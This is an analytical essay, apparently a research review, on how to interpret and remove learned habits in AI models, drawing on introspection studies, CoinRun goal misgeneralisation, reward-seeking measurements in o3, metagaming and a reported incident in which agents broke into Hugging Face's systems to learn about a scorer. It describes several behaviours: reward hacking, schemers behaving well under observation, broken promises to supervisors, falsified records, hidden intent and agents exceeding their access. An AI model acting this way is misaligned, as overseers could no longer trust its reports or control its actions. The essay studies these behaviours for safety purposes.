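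The players' comments make it more likely that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on another square to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the natural one. The grandmaster had missed this idea, but after seeing AlphaZero's moves he could explain that the provoked pawn would give White a target for a later attack.

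The researchers taught the concepts by example, which is how Polanyi said masters teach apprentices an art that nobody can specify in detail. The results suggest that people can learn some of what a trained network contains and then state part of it. This counts against Cheng's claim, because a concept can be both valuable and at least partly explainable. But the researchers deliberately chose concepts that were easy to teach, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn.

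### Can a model explain itself?

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, can answer questions about themselves, but the evidence on people is a reason not to take those answers at face value. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices by giving reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused those choices.

Reasoning models can make similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues test this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting a hint about the answer in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used such hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary questions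 without planted hints. The reasoning models it tested were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept that a model shows a minimal form of introspection when it correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program draws tokens. They do not count a model's description of how it wrote a creative piece as introspection, because the description could simply come from what people have written about writing.

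*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests introspection more directly by changing models' internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was processing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time when he chose the layer and strength of the injection well. The models may have made up other details in their answers.

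In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that models in such tests detect only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its internal activity. Four openly available models still often reported an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They also re-examined studies in which models had predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers predicted the labels equally well from the input alone.

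A network can also contain information that it doesn't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. They compared its answers with those of a linear probe that read its activity.

| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
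| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model answered at chance, although the location was easy to read from its activity. "Knowing" is too strong a word for this, even if it looks like a literal case of knowing more than one can tell. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before any training, so the network's structure alone carries some of the information. The later success is also fragile. The released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered a different layer.

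Other results give more support to models' self-reports. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, though they struggled when the behaviour involved long outputs. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, but that this ability does not transfer easily across models or tasks. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds that changes in internal activity cause changes in what models report. These studies suggest that not every self-report is invented, but they don't show whether a particular report is reliable.

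### What a model's account of its habit is worth

Most of these experiments concern a model's present state, but in *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied reports of learned habits. They trained copies of a model to have known habits, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and then trained a small set of extra weights, an adapter, to make each copy describe its own habits. They tested the adapter on copies with habits not used in its training. Qwen3 models of three sizes described their habits less than 10% of the time without the adapter, and the largest did so 77.3% of the time with it.

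The adapter was less successful with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this aim. The model reported 2 of its 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but it never mentioned the aim that connected them. A model may therefore be able to report what it tends to do but not why. The extra training also changes the model's answers, so an answer obtained through an adapter is closer to an instrument reading than to the model's own account.

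Another reason to doubt what models say about why they have a habit is that training updates their weights without giving them a record of which rollouts scored well. The effect for which a habit was reinforced depends on those scores, so even a model that could perfectly observe its present activity might not know why training kept the habit. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing scored rollouts, which the finished model could not have consulted. A habit's causal role is also hard to observe through introspection, because finding it requires comparing what happens with and without the habit. Introspection should be most useful for identifying a model's goals, because the model would have to represent them now.

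Researchers should treat a model's account of its habit as a hypothesis. If Claude says that it tells people to go to bed because they seem tired, researchers can vary the signs of tiredness in a conversation and see whether the advice changes. They can also show another model the same conversations and ask it to explain the habit. If the other model's explanation predicts Claude's behaviour equally well, Claude's account adds nothing an outsider could not have guessed.

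## When the purpose may be the model's own goal

When Claude tells someone to go to bed, it may be producing a phrase common in late conversations, or it may represent the person as tired and be trying to get them to rest. The person's rest is the model's own goal only in the second case.

Showing that a model has a goal takes more than a good result. The model must represent the outcome in some form, and it should try another way of reaching that outcome when its usual one is blocked. It should also pursue the same outcome in settings that differ from its training, because a habit learned in one setting can look purposeful until the setting changes.

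### Thermostats, agents and the Sokoban player

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that something really has beliefs and desires if people can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. For example, someone who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still predict that it will move a threatened queen.

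Treating a thermostat this way adds little, because a description of its switch predicts as much as saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Dennett noted that the same device could regulate the water level in a tank, so little about it ties its internal state to warmth. It may have a crude representation of temperature, such as a metal strip that bends as the room cools. But if someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat keeps its switch closed, because it has no other way to warm the room.

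A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. If every exit is on the right, we can predict what the maze agent will do by assuming its goal is to reach the exit, even though it always turns right. Requiring the agent to represent the outcome is therefore stricter than Dennett's test, which only requires the prediction to succeed.

In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", Patrick Butlin argues that systems which learn from reward by interacting with an environment meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He distinguishes this from acting for reasons, which he thinks such systems can do if they also use a model of the environment to look ahead. Even if he is right, an observer can be wrong about which goal a particular agent has.

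The circling Sokoban agent shows why we need to ask separately whether each outcome is the model's own goal. The agent's moves depend on its plan for the boxes, and it replaces a path when an obstacle blocks it, so getting boxes onto targets is a plausible goal, at least within Sokoban. Gaining time to think by circling is not a plausible goal, because the network does not seem to represent that it is circling.

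### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes the best-known experiment on mistaken goals. It used the video game CoinRun, in which a player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the game. An agent that sought the coin would therefore have earned the same reward as one that simply went right.

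When the researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

Bayes' rule shows why the training record could not have revealed the problem. The odds between two explanations after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

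P(coin | data) / P(right | data) = [P(data | coin) / P(data | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

Here "coin" means that the agent seeks the coin, and "right" means that it only goes right. Both predict the same behaviour in training, so the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and the odds stay the same however many levels the agent completes.

Moving the coin changes the ratio. If a coin-seeker would get a moved coin in 95% of levels, and an agent that only goes right would run into it in 59%, each missed coin multiplies the odds in favour of going right by about 8, while each collected coin divides them by only 1.6. Four missed coins in ten levels would turn even odds into about 260 to 1 for going right, so ten well-chosen levels can be more informative than all of training.

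The 59% is close to a real result. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. The researchers also programmed a player to choose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. When the coin was moved, this random player got it 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. An agent can therefore collect most of the coins without seeking them, so the success rate alone is a poor test of its goal.

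More varied training largely removes the error. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. Even with this small variation, going right and seeking the coin earned different rewards.

Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried to make CoinRun agents ask for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, the coin was never the agent's goal, although the designers rewarded the agent for reaching it.

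This doesn't show that the agent's goal was to reach the right-hand end instead. *CoinRun* shows the trained agent jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it. An agent whose only goal was to reach the wall would have had no reason to keep jumping. A habit of moving right explains this at least as well, and the name "goal misgeneralisation" implies a goal that the experiment does not establish. A better test would be a level where the only way to reach the right-hand end is to walk a long way left first.

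### Why reward need not be the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 against the common assumption that a system trained on reward will want reward. He uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He does not expect training to produce such agents by default.

He argues that an update strengthens the computations that led to the reward. If a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If thoughts about reward played no part in the robot's decision, the update doesn't strengthen them. Similarly, we wouldn't expect the robot to start pursuing blue walls just because the room's walls were blue each time it succeeded.

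Training that selects for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that aim at reward, because it selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. Selection for reaching the coin, for example, was also selection for going right. Turner argues that if selecting for reward had to produce agents that aim at it, then evolution, which selected for reproductive success, should have produced people who aim at that. Instead, people mostly pursue food, friendship and other things that went along with reproductive success.

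Turner adds that an agent that already cares about tidying has a reason not to press the button. If it understood that pressing the button would train it to press the button, it could predict that it would later tidy less. This part of the argument applies only to agents that have goals and understand their own training.

Not everyone accepts the conclusion. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports that the writer Gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner limits his argument mainly to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, and accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would pursue it.

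Turner acknowledged in 2025 that language models raise a further difficulty. The robot had no thoughts about reward at the start of its training, but a base model has already been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders. Reasoning such as "the checker will probably look for this" can therefore occur in a rollout from the start, and training can reinforce it if it leads to better scores. Turner's argument still shows that reward does not have to become the goal, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in a particular language model.

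"Reward hacking" means raising a score by means the designers did not intend, as when a model writes the expected test results into its code. The model may be aiming at the score, or it may have learned to write such code whenever tests are hard to pass. Its high score does not show which explanation is right.

### Different motives with the same training record

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model as a way to think about such cases. It treats a trained system as the outcome of competition between "cognitive patterns", meaning parts of its computation that determine its actions. The question is then which patterns produce actions during training that cause training to keep those patterns.

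A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several kinds of pattern that training would favour. Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or aim for something close to selection, such as reward. Schemers aim to be selected because it would give them power to pursue some other goal later. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims and habits that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results into code.

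If one way of behaving earns the most reward, the best version of each pattern behaves that way, and the training record fits them all. The behaviour also has the same reinforced effect in each case. This extends the lesson of CoinRun to motives that are much harder to separate than going right and seeking a coin. The patterns should come apart when circumstances change:

| Change | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Bundle of habits |
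|---|---|---|---|
| The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | Switches to the newly rewarded behaviour | Also switches, while grading affects its future | Mostly carries on as before |
| The model believes that nobody is grading it or can change it | Loses its usual guide, so its behaviour is hard to predict | Stops conforming and pursues its long-term goal | Mostly carries on as before |
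| A high score now would cost the model influence later | Takes the score | Gives up the score | Does whatever training made usual in similar situations |
| An unfamiliar way to get a high score appears | Uses it | Uses it if that helps its long-term goal | Probably misses it |

Changing what a model believes about the grader can distinguish a bundle of habits from a reward-seeker or a schemer. Telling a reward-seeker from a schemer requires a situation where reward conflicts with later influence. That situation is especially hard to set up, because a schemer that suspected a test would keep behaving well.

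According to the follow-up, the behavioural selection model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them, which could be the main influence. It also leaves out anything like culture, through which copies of a model could influence one another after training. The comparison concerns patterns that do as well as possible in training, but real training also keeps useless behaviour, such as GRPO's long wrong answers. A real model may contain some of each pattern, with none in the form that does best in training.

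### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research made a version of the first change in the table. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, and they measure it by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs.

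Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants would be simpler, but it can fail. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers instead fine-tuned each copy on invented articles and textbooks that treated the belief as fact. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the Python language, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

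grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the leadership prefers them)

If the copies wrote comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Merely mentioning comprehensions in the documents might make any model write more of them, but both copies read about both styles, so subtracting one rate from the other should largely cancel this effect.

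The researchers applied the method to stages of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour over 14 coding evaluations tended to grow during reinforcement, though not equally in all of them. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

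In a more serious test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of o3's training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

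In the honesty condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late model mostly kept its promise anyway, so its honesty was not deference to its developer. The gaps are more informative than the individual rates, because at the early stage both sets of documents made the model more honest than before. The researchers suspect that simply reading about honesty had this effect.

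The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes three models that the team trained to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it was trained to please. Training another model to reward hack raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

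The late model's coding style and honesty both depended on what it took to be the grader's preferences, so some representation of those preferences was guiding it. This is much better evidence of a goal than a high score is. One transcript also fits Turner's description of a reward optimiser. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues selected that transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

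The researchers point out that the method cannot show whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or for some further purpose. The results also come from one model's training run, at stages that were followed by safety training. A model may behave this way in tasks that resemble its training but differently in ordinary conversation.

### Models that reason about being tested

Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs because a model's stated reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives. But changes in that reasoning can still suggest where to look for them. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that o3 sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in an alignment test. They also reported that this affected how often it misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced the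 remarks to training. The share of alignment-test samples containing them rose from 2% to 20.6% during a period of reinforcement learning that included no alignment tasks and came before any safety training, while the share in ability tests stayed at zero.

The researchers also measured a broader habit called metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model was given. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will check its code is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated. Metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase, because in one test metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

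The model seems to have become more inclined to bring up the possibility that it was being tested, but not much better at recognising tests. When asked directly whether a recorded task was real or a test, it did not improve significantly over the same period.

One OpenAI experiment comes closer to testing for a goal. The model was told that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation grew during training in this version, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. This may be because the model had something to gain from doing badly, or because a rule against doing well is stranger and so prompts more reasoning about what the test is for.

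In a test where a model could give a safety board false answers, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but misbehaved about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The researchers say that reading the chain of thought did not directly reveal why it misbehaved. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar difficulty in telling whether a model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Almost any mention of reward led to layers of reasoning about what others wanted the model to think, which "permits nearly any interpretation". *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

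Better behaviour after safety training is hard to interpret for the same reason. In a test of whether models falsify records, o3's misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in reinforcement training to 0.7% in the released version, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have acquired better motives or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In another experiment, special training reduced o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that some of that improvement may reflect a greater ability to recognise tests.

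### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

In a real incident in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents' main goal was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. METR's investigators had access to about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their chains of thought.

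The conclusion rests partly on a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records. METR notes that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how they were scored.

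The agents' situation makes the conclusion more plausible. Many were convinced that the permitted method could not solve their tasks, and they expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer. A correct answer would have been of little use to them if the scorer rejected it. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the agents were responding to the scorer as they imagined it, which suggests that they represented it in some form. They also tried new approaches when earlier ones failed, as we would expect of an agent with a goal.

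But understanding the scorer was probably a means to something else. Some agents cared about more than their own score, since they knowingly risked their chance of passing to get information for the others. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, so a learned habit of cooperation may have contributed. Many agents also had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and went along in the hope of finding something useful.

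The counts are uncertain. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Even if the stated reasons were classified correctly, they may not be the real causes of the actions.

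METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, a question outside the agreed scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to study the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose. One way to start would be to give copies of the main model opposite beliefs about what a scorer checks, then test in a harmless simulation whether they still looked for information about the scorer. METR could not have done this itself, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident and restricted access to it.

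## The risk of changing a behaviour before it is understood

If a model's agents break into other people's computers, a company can justify deactivating the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, even if nobody knows why the agents did it. The choice is harder with milder habits, because removing one may take away something the model needs, but waiting to understand it means putting up with it in the meantime.

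### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument for waiting comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton, in *The Thing* (1929). He imagines a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to "go away and think", and says he may get permission to destroy the fence once he can say what it is for (quoted in Farnam Street's *Chesterton's Fence*).

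The argument depends on four premises:

1. Somebody put the fence there on purpose.
2. People who go to that trouble usually have a reason.
3. The reason may still hold, even if a newcomer can't see it.
4. Finding the reason costs less than removing a fence that people need.

Chesterton's rule against removing a fence before learning why it was built assumes that someone built it for a reason, which is false of unplanned behaviour by definition. Farnam Street, a website about decision making, defends the rule on the grounds that fences don't appear by accident. However, a model can pick up habits by accident during training. The closest thing such a habit can have to a builder's reason is an effect that training reinforced, and a phrase that became common by luck has no such effect. Someone who followed the rule strictly could never remove that phrase, because it has no use to discover.

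An effect that training rewarded is also a weaker reason to keep a behaviour than a builder's purpose is to keep a fence. People usually build fences to benefit someone, but a model's habit may have spread because a faulty reward model scored it highly.

The third premise is more plausible but ambiguous. Farnam Street's short version of the rule is to find out why people put the fence up, while Chesterton's wiser reformer asks what use it has. For a trained habit, the first question is about its reinforced effect and the second about its causal role. The difference matters for the arithmetic tutor. Training kept its second pass because that pass caught slips, so a developer who knew only this might remove it once the model had a calculator. Students would then lose the example that taught them to check their own work.

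### Parts that came to matter later

The blogger Jeff Kaufman calls parts like this "accidentally load-bearing". Other things have come to depend on them, though nobody installed them to hold anything up. For example, a partition wall can end up supporting the floor above if the joists sag onto it, and the builder's plans would not show this.

Something similar could happen during training, because each token a model writes depends on the text before it. Suppose the phrase "let us tread carefully" becomes common by luck, and careful working often happens to follow it. Later updates could teach the model to work carefully after that phrase in particular. Deleting the phrase would then do harm, although it was useless when it first spread. In a human parallel, one reader of 1a3orn's essay on odd reasoning silently chants "math math math" before thinking about mathematics, which seems to bring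 on the right frame of mind.

In the same discussion, Jozdien points out that a model may do worse without its odd words simply because it is used to having them. This makes removal tests harder to interpret, since the words may contribute nothing except familiarity. But the dependence is still real, and the product will get worse if the words suddenly disappear. Retraining gives a model a chance to adapt, so a sudden ban may overstate how much a gradual removal would hurt performance.

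People can also come to depend on a model's habit. Companies monitor reasoning models by reading their chains of thought, which works only while the models write down their intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" during training left much of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

### The cost of keeping to one language

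R1-Zero's habit of mixing English and Chinese made its reasoning hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it therefore added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

On easy questions, this reward can push hard against a few foreign words, whether or not they were useful. A chain of thought with 1% of its words in Chinese loses only 0.01, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers to an easy question are correct, seven are entirely in English, and one has 1% of its words in Chinese. Their rewards then differ only because of language, and the mixed answer gets an advantage of −2.65. That is the same size as the +2.65 that a correct answer gets when the other seven are wrong.

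*DeepSeek-R1* measured the effect of the language reward on a model with seven billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more during training. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The experiment doesn't show how much the reward reduced the performance of R1 itself, which is far larger.

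*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of removing language mixing from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems. Preventing it from writing English words lowered its accuracy on these problems by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems, but raised its accuracy on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination.

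Li and colleagues conclude that mixing languages is a "strategic reasoning behavior". Their results support the weaker claim that switching to English helps with some problems and hurts with others. They suggest that the model does better on the examination questions in Chinese but switches to English anyway, out of a habit that is generally useful. They also acknowledge that such a strict ban on mixing may itself lower accuracy.

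Their next experiment shows what a developer could gain by understanding the habit first. They compared answers with and without a language switch at a single point, and labelled each switch as helpful, harmful or neutral. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the model's internal activity, and used it to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy over leaving the model alone by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination questions. The gains varied between runs, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. If the gains are real, the best policy is to keep some switches and remove others, which a general reward for using one language can't do.

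The effect on accuracy also depends on which language a developer enforces. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved their accuracy. But *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that reasoning only in Korean clearly lowered accuracy. The best method in most of its comparisons was a planned mixture, with names, quotations and key terms in Korean and the rest in English. Accuracy seems to fall most when developers confine models to a language they reason badly in.

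Higher accuracy isn't always worth having. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small model trained to reason and answer in the user's language. When the researchers left out the reward for doing so, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English, which would be little help to a user who can't read it.

Newer models still mix languages. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share in GPT-5's. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, but they were also more common when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops. A penalty on non-Latin text would discourage it in both cases. It could also remove a visible sign that the reasoning had gone wrong, without stopping the loops.

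### What safety training did to o3

Changing one behaviour can also create another, as safety training seems to have done with o3's long repetitions. That training included fine-tuning on chains of thought, and a researcher who worked on the original study of o3's reasoning claimed in the 2026 online discussion that this had multiplied the repeated words. In transcripts from before safety training, odd single words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common, but long runs such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer. The researcher was surprised, because they had understood from OpenAI's statements that safety training hardly affected how readable the reasoning was.

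The difference between the two stages is good evidence that something in safety training increased the repetitions. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning on chains of thought was responsible, because safety training may have changed other things too. OpenAI has released only a few of the earlier transcripts. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the model from the same earlier stage, one with the examples of reasoning and one with only the final answers.

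The effects on metagaming (reasoning about grading or oversight) were just as uneven. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's post for OpenAI compares o3 late in its reinforcement training, before any safety training, with the released model:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions where a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
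| Records that the model could falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The first row shows the habit almost unchanged, and in the second both metagaming and misbehaviour increased. A developer who looked only at the last row would think that safety training had removed the habit.

If the last row shows only that the model stopped writing such thoughts down, then changing a behaviour too early can also make it harder to study, because it no longer appears in the text. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that OpenAI is using the metagaming that models still write out to check new methods of detecting it. A company can reduce this problem by saving the model's weights before each change. The comparison in the table was possible only because OpenAI could still test an earlier stage of o3.

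### Useful habits that training removes by itself

Reinforcement training can also remove a habit without anyone deciding to remove it. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, fine-tuned a small OLMo-3 model on worked solutions to logic puzzles, then trained it on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Neither stage included mathematics problems. They tested the model on 100 hard olympiad problems and used a classifier to label what it was doing in each stretch of its reasoning.

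During reinforcement, the model spent a growing share of its reasoning on calculating and checking. On the olympiad problems, its tentative proposals fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per attempt, and the number of times it abandoned an approach and went back fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The researchers suggest that the model had become good at choosing the right approach to a puzzle, so trying others mostly wasted effort. But the first approach is more likely to fail on a harder problem.

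To preserve these habits, Maniparambil and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a novelty bonus, an extra reward for correct answers whose reasoning contained steps the model would have been unlikely to produce before reinforcement. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, and hypothesising recovered to about 60% of its earlier level.

The main measure was pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

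1 − (1 − p)³²

For a problem with p = 1%, this is about 27.5%, so the measure can reveal abilities that a single attempt would almost always miss.

| Stage | Solved in a single attempt | Solved at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement | 2.8% | 29% |
| After reinforcement with the novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

Suppressing the two habits seems to explain the seven-point gap, but the evidence for this is thin. The bonus rewarded any unusual route to a correct answer, so it may have helped in other ways. On the 16 problems that only the copy with the bonus solved, 24 of its 512 attempts succeeded. Only three of those 24 contained the patterns of trying and abandoning approaches that the researchers were looking for. These patterns were much rarer in failed attempts (8 of 488), so they may well help, but they can't account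 for most of the successes.

The copy without the bonus also solved nine problems that the other did not. If each of these 25 problems had been equally likely to favour either copy, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. The researchers describe their analysis as a diagnostic tool, not a causal proof.

Whether the model needs these habits also depends on the task. On the training puzzle Bridges, ordinary reinforcement raised accuracy from 28% to 79.5%, but the copy with the bonus reached only 46%. A developer who cared about puzzles could reasonably regard suppressing the habits as an improvement. If the developer cared about mathematics but measured only single attempts, they would have seen no change worth investigating.

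### When waiting costs more

All these cases give reasons for caution, but some habits do harm whatever they are for, and delay lets the harm continue. If a model falsifies safety records, a company should stop it without waiting to find out whether it falsifies them to get a higher score or has merely learned to fill in the expected numbers. The purpose matters more when the company chooses a lasting repair.

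Waiting can also let a habit spread to later models, as the goblins did, because each month of delay can add more examples of it to their training text.

Chesterton's advice to go away and think before removing anything would also rule out some of the best ways of finding out what a habit does, because researchers usually find out by suppressing it. Taufeeque and colleagues learned about the Sokoban agent's circles by making it stand still instead, and researchers who banned the word "wait" found that models could largely do without it. Neither intervention altered the trained network, so the researchers could run it again without the change.

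A rough calculation can help to decide between acting and waiting. Let p be the chance that the model needs the habit, L the loss from removing it if so, h the harm it does each week and t the number of weeks that a study would take. Studying the habit first is worthwhile if

p × L > h × t

Suppose a coding assistant copies out every file before editing it, and the extra computing costs its maker $20,000 a week. The maker thinks there is a 10% chance that the copying prevents mistakes. If it does, retraining the model to stop would cost $1 million in spoiled work and further retraining. Removing the habit at once therefore has an expected cost of $100,000. Studying the habit first costs $20,000 for each week the copying continues, so a study is worth doing only if it takes less than five weeks.

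This assumes that the study always gives the right answer and that the company could then easily keep whatever benefit the copying provides. If the study would detect a real need only half the time, it would prevent only half of the expected loss, and the limit would fall to two and a half weeks.

The answer changes much more if the company can reverse its decision. Suppose it can suppress the copying with a setting, would notice any increase in mistakes within a week, and could then switch the copying back on. The loss might be only $50,000 if it suppressed the copying for all users, or $2,500 if it did so for one user in twenty.

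| Way of removing the habit | Loss if the model needs it | Longest study worth doing first, if p = 10% | If p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $1,000,000 | 5 weeks | 20 weeks |
| A setting for all users | $50,000 | Less than 2 days | 1 week |
| A setting for one user in twenty | $2,500 | About 2 hours | About 8 hours |

The higher probability might suit a habit that survived training even though it lowered the reward, because a presumption in favour of undesigned practices is most reasonable in such cases. Even then, the company should try the small reversible change almost at once. The trial also provides much of the information that a study would, by showing whether mistakes increase without the copying.

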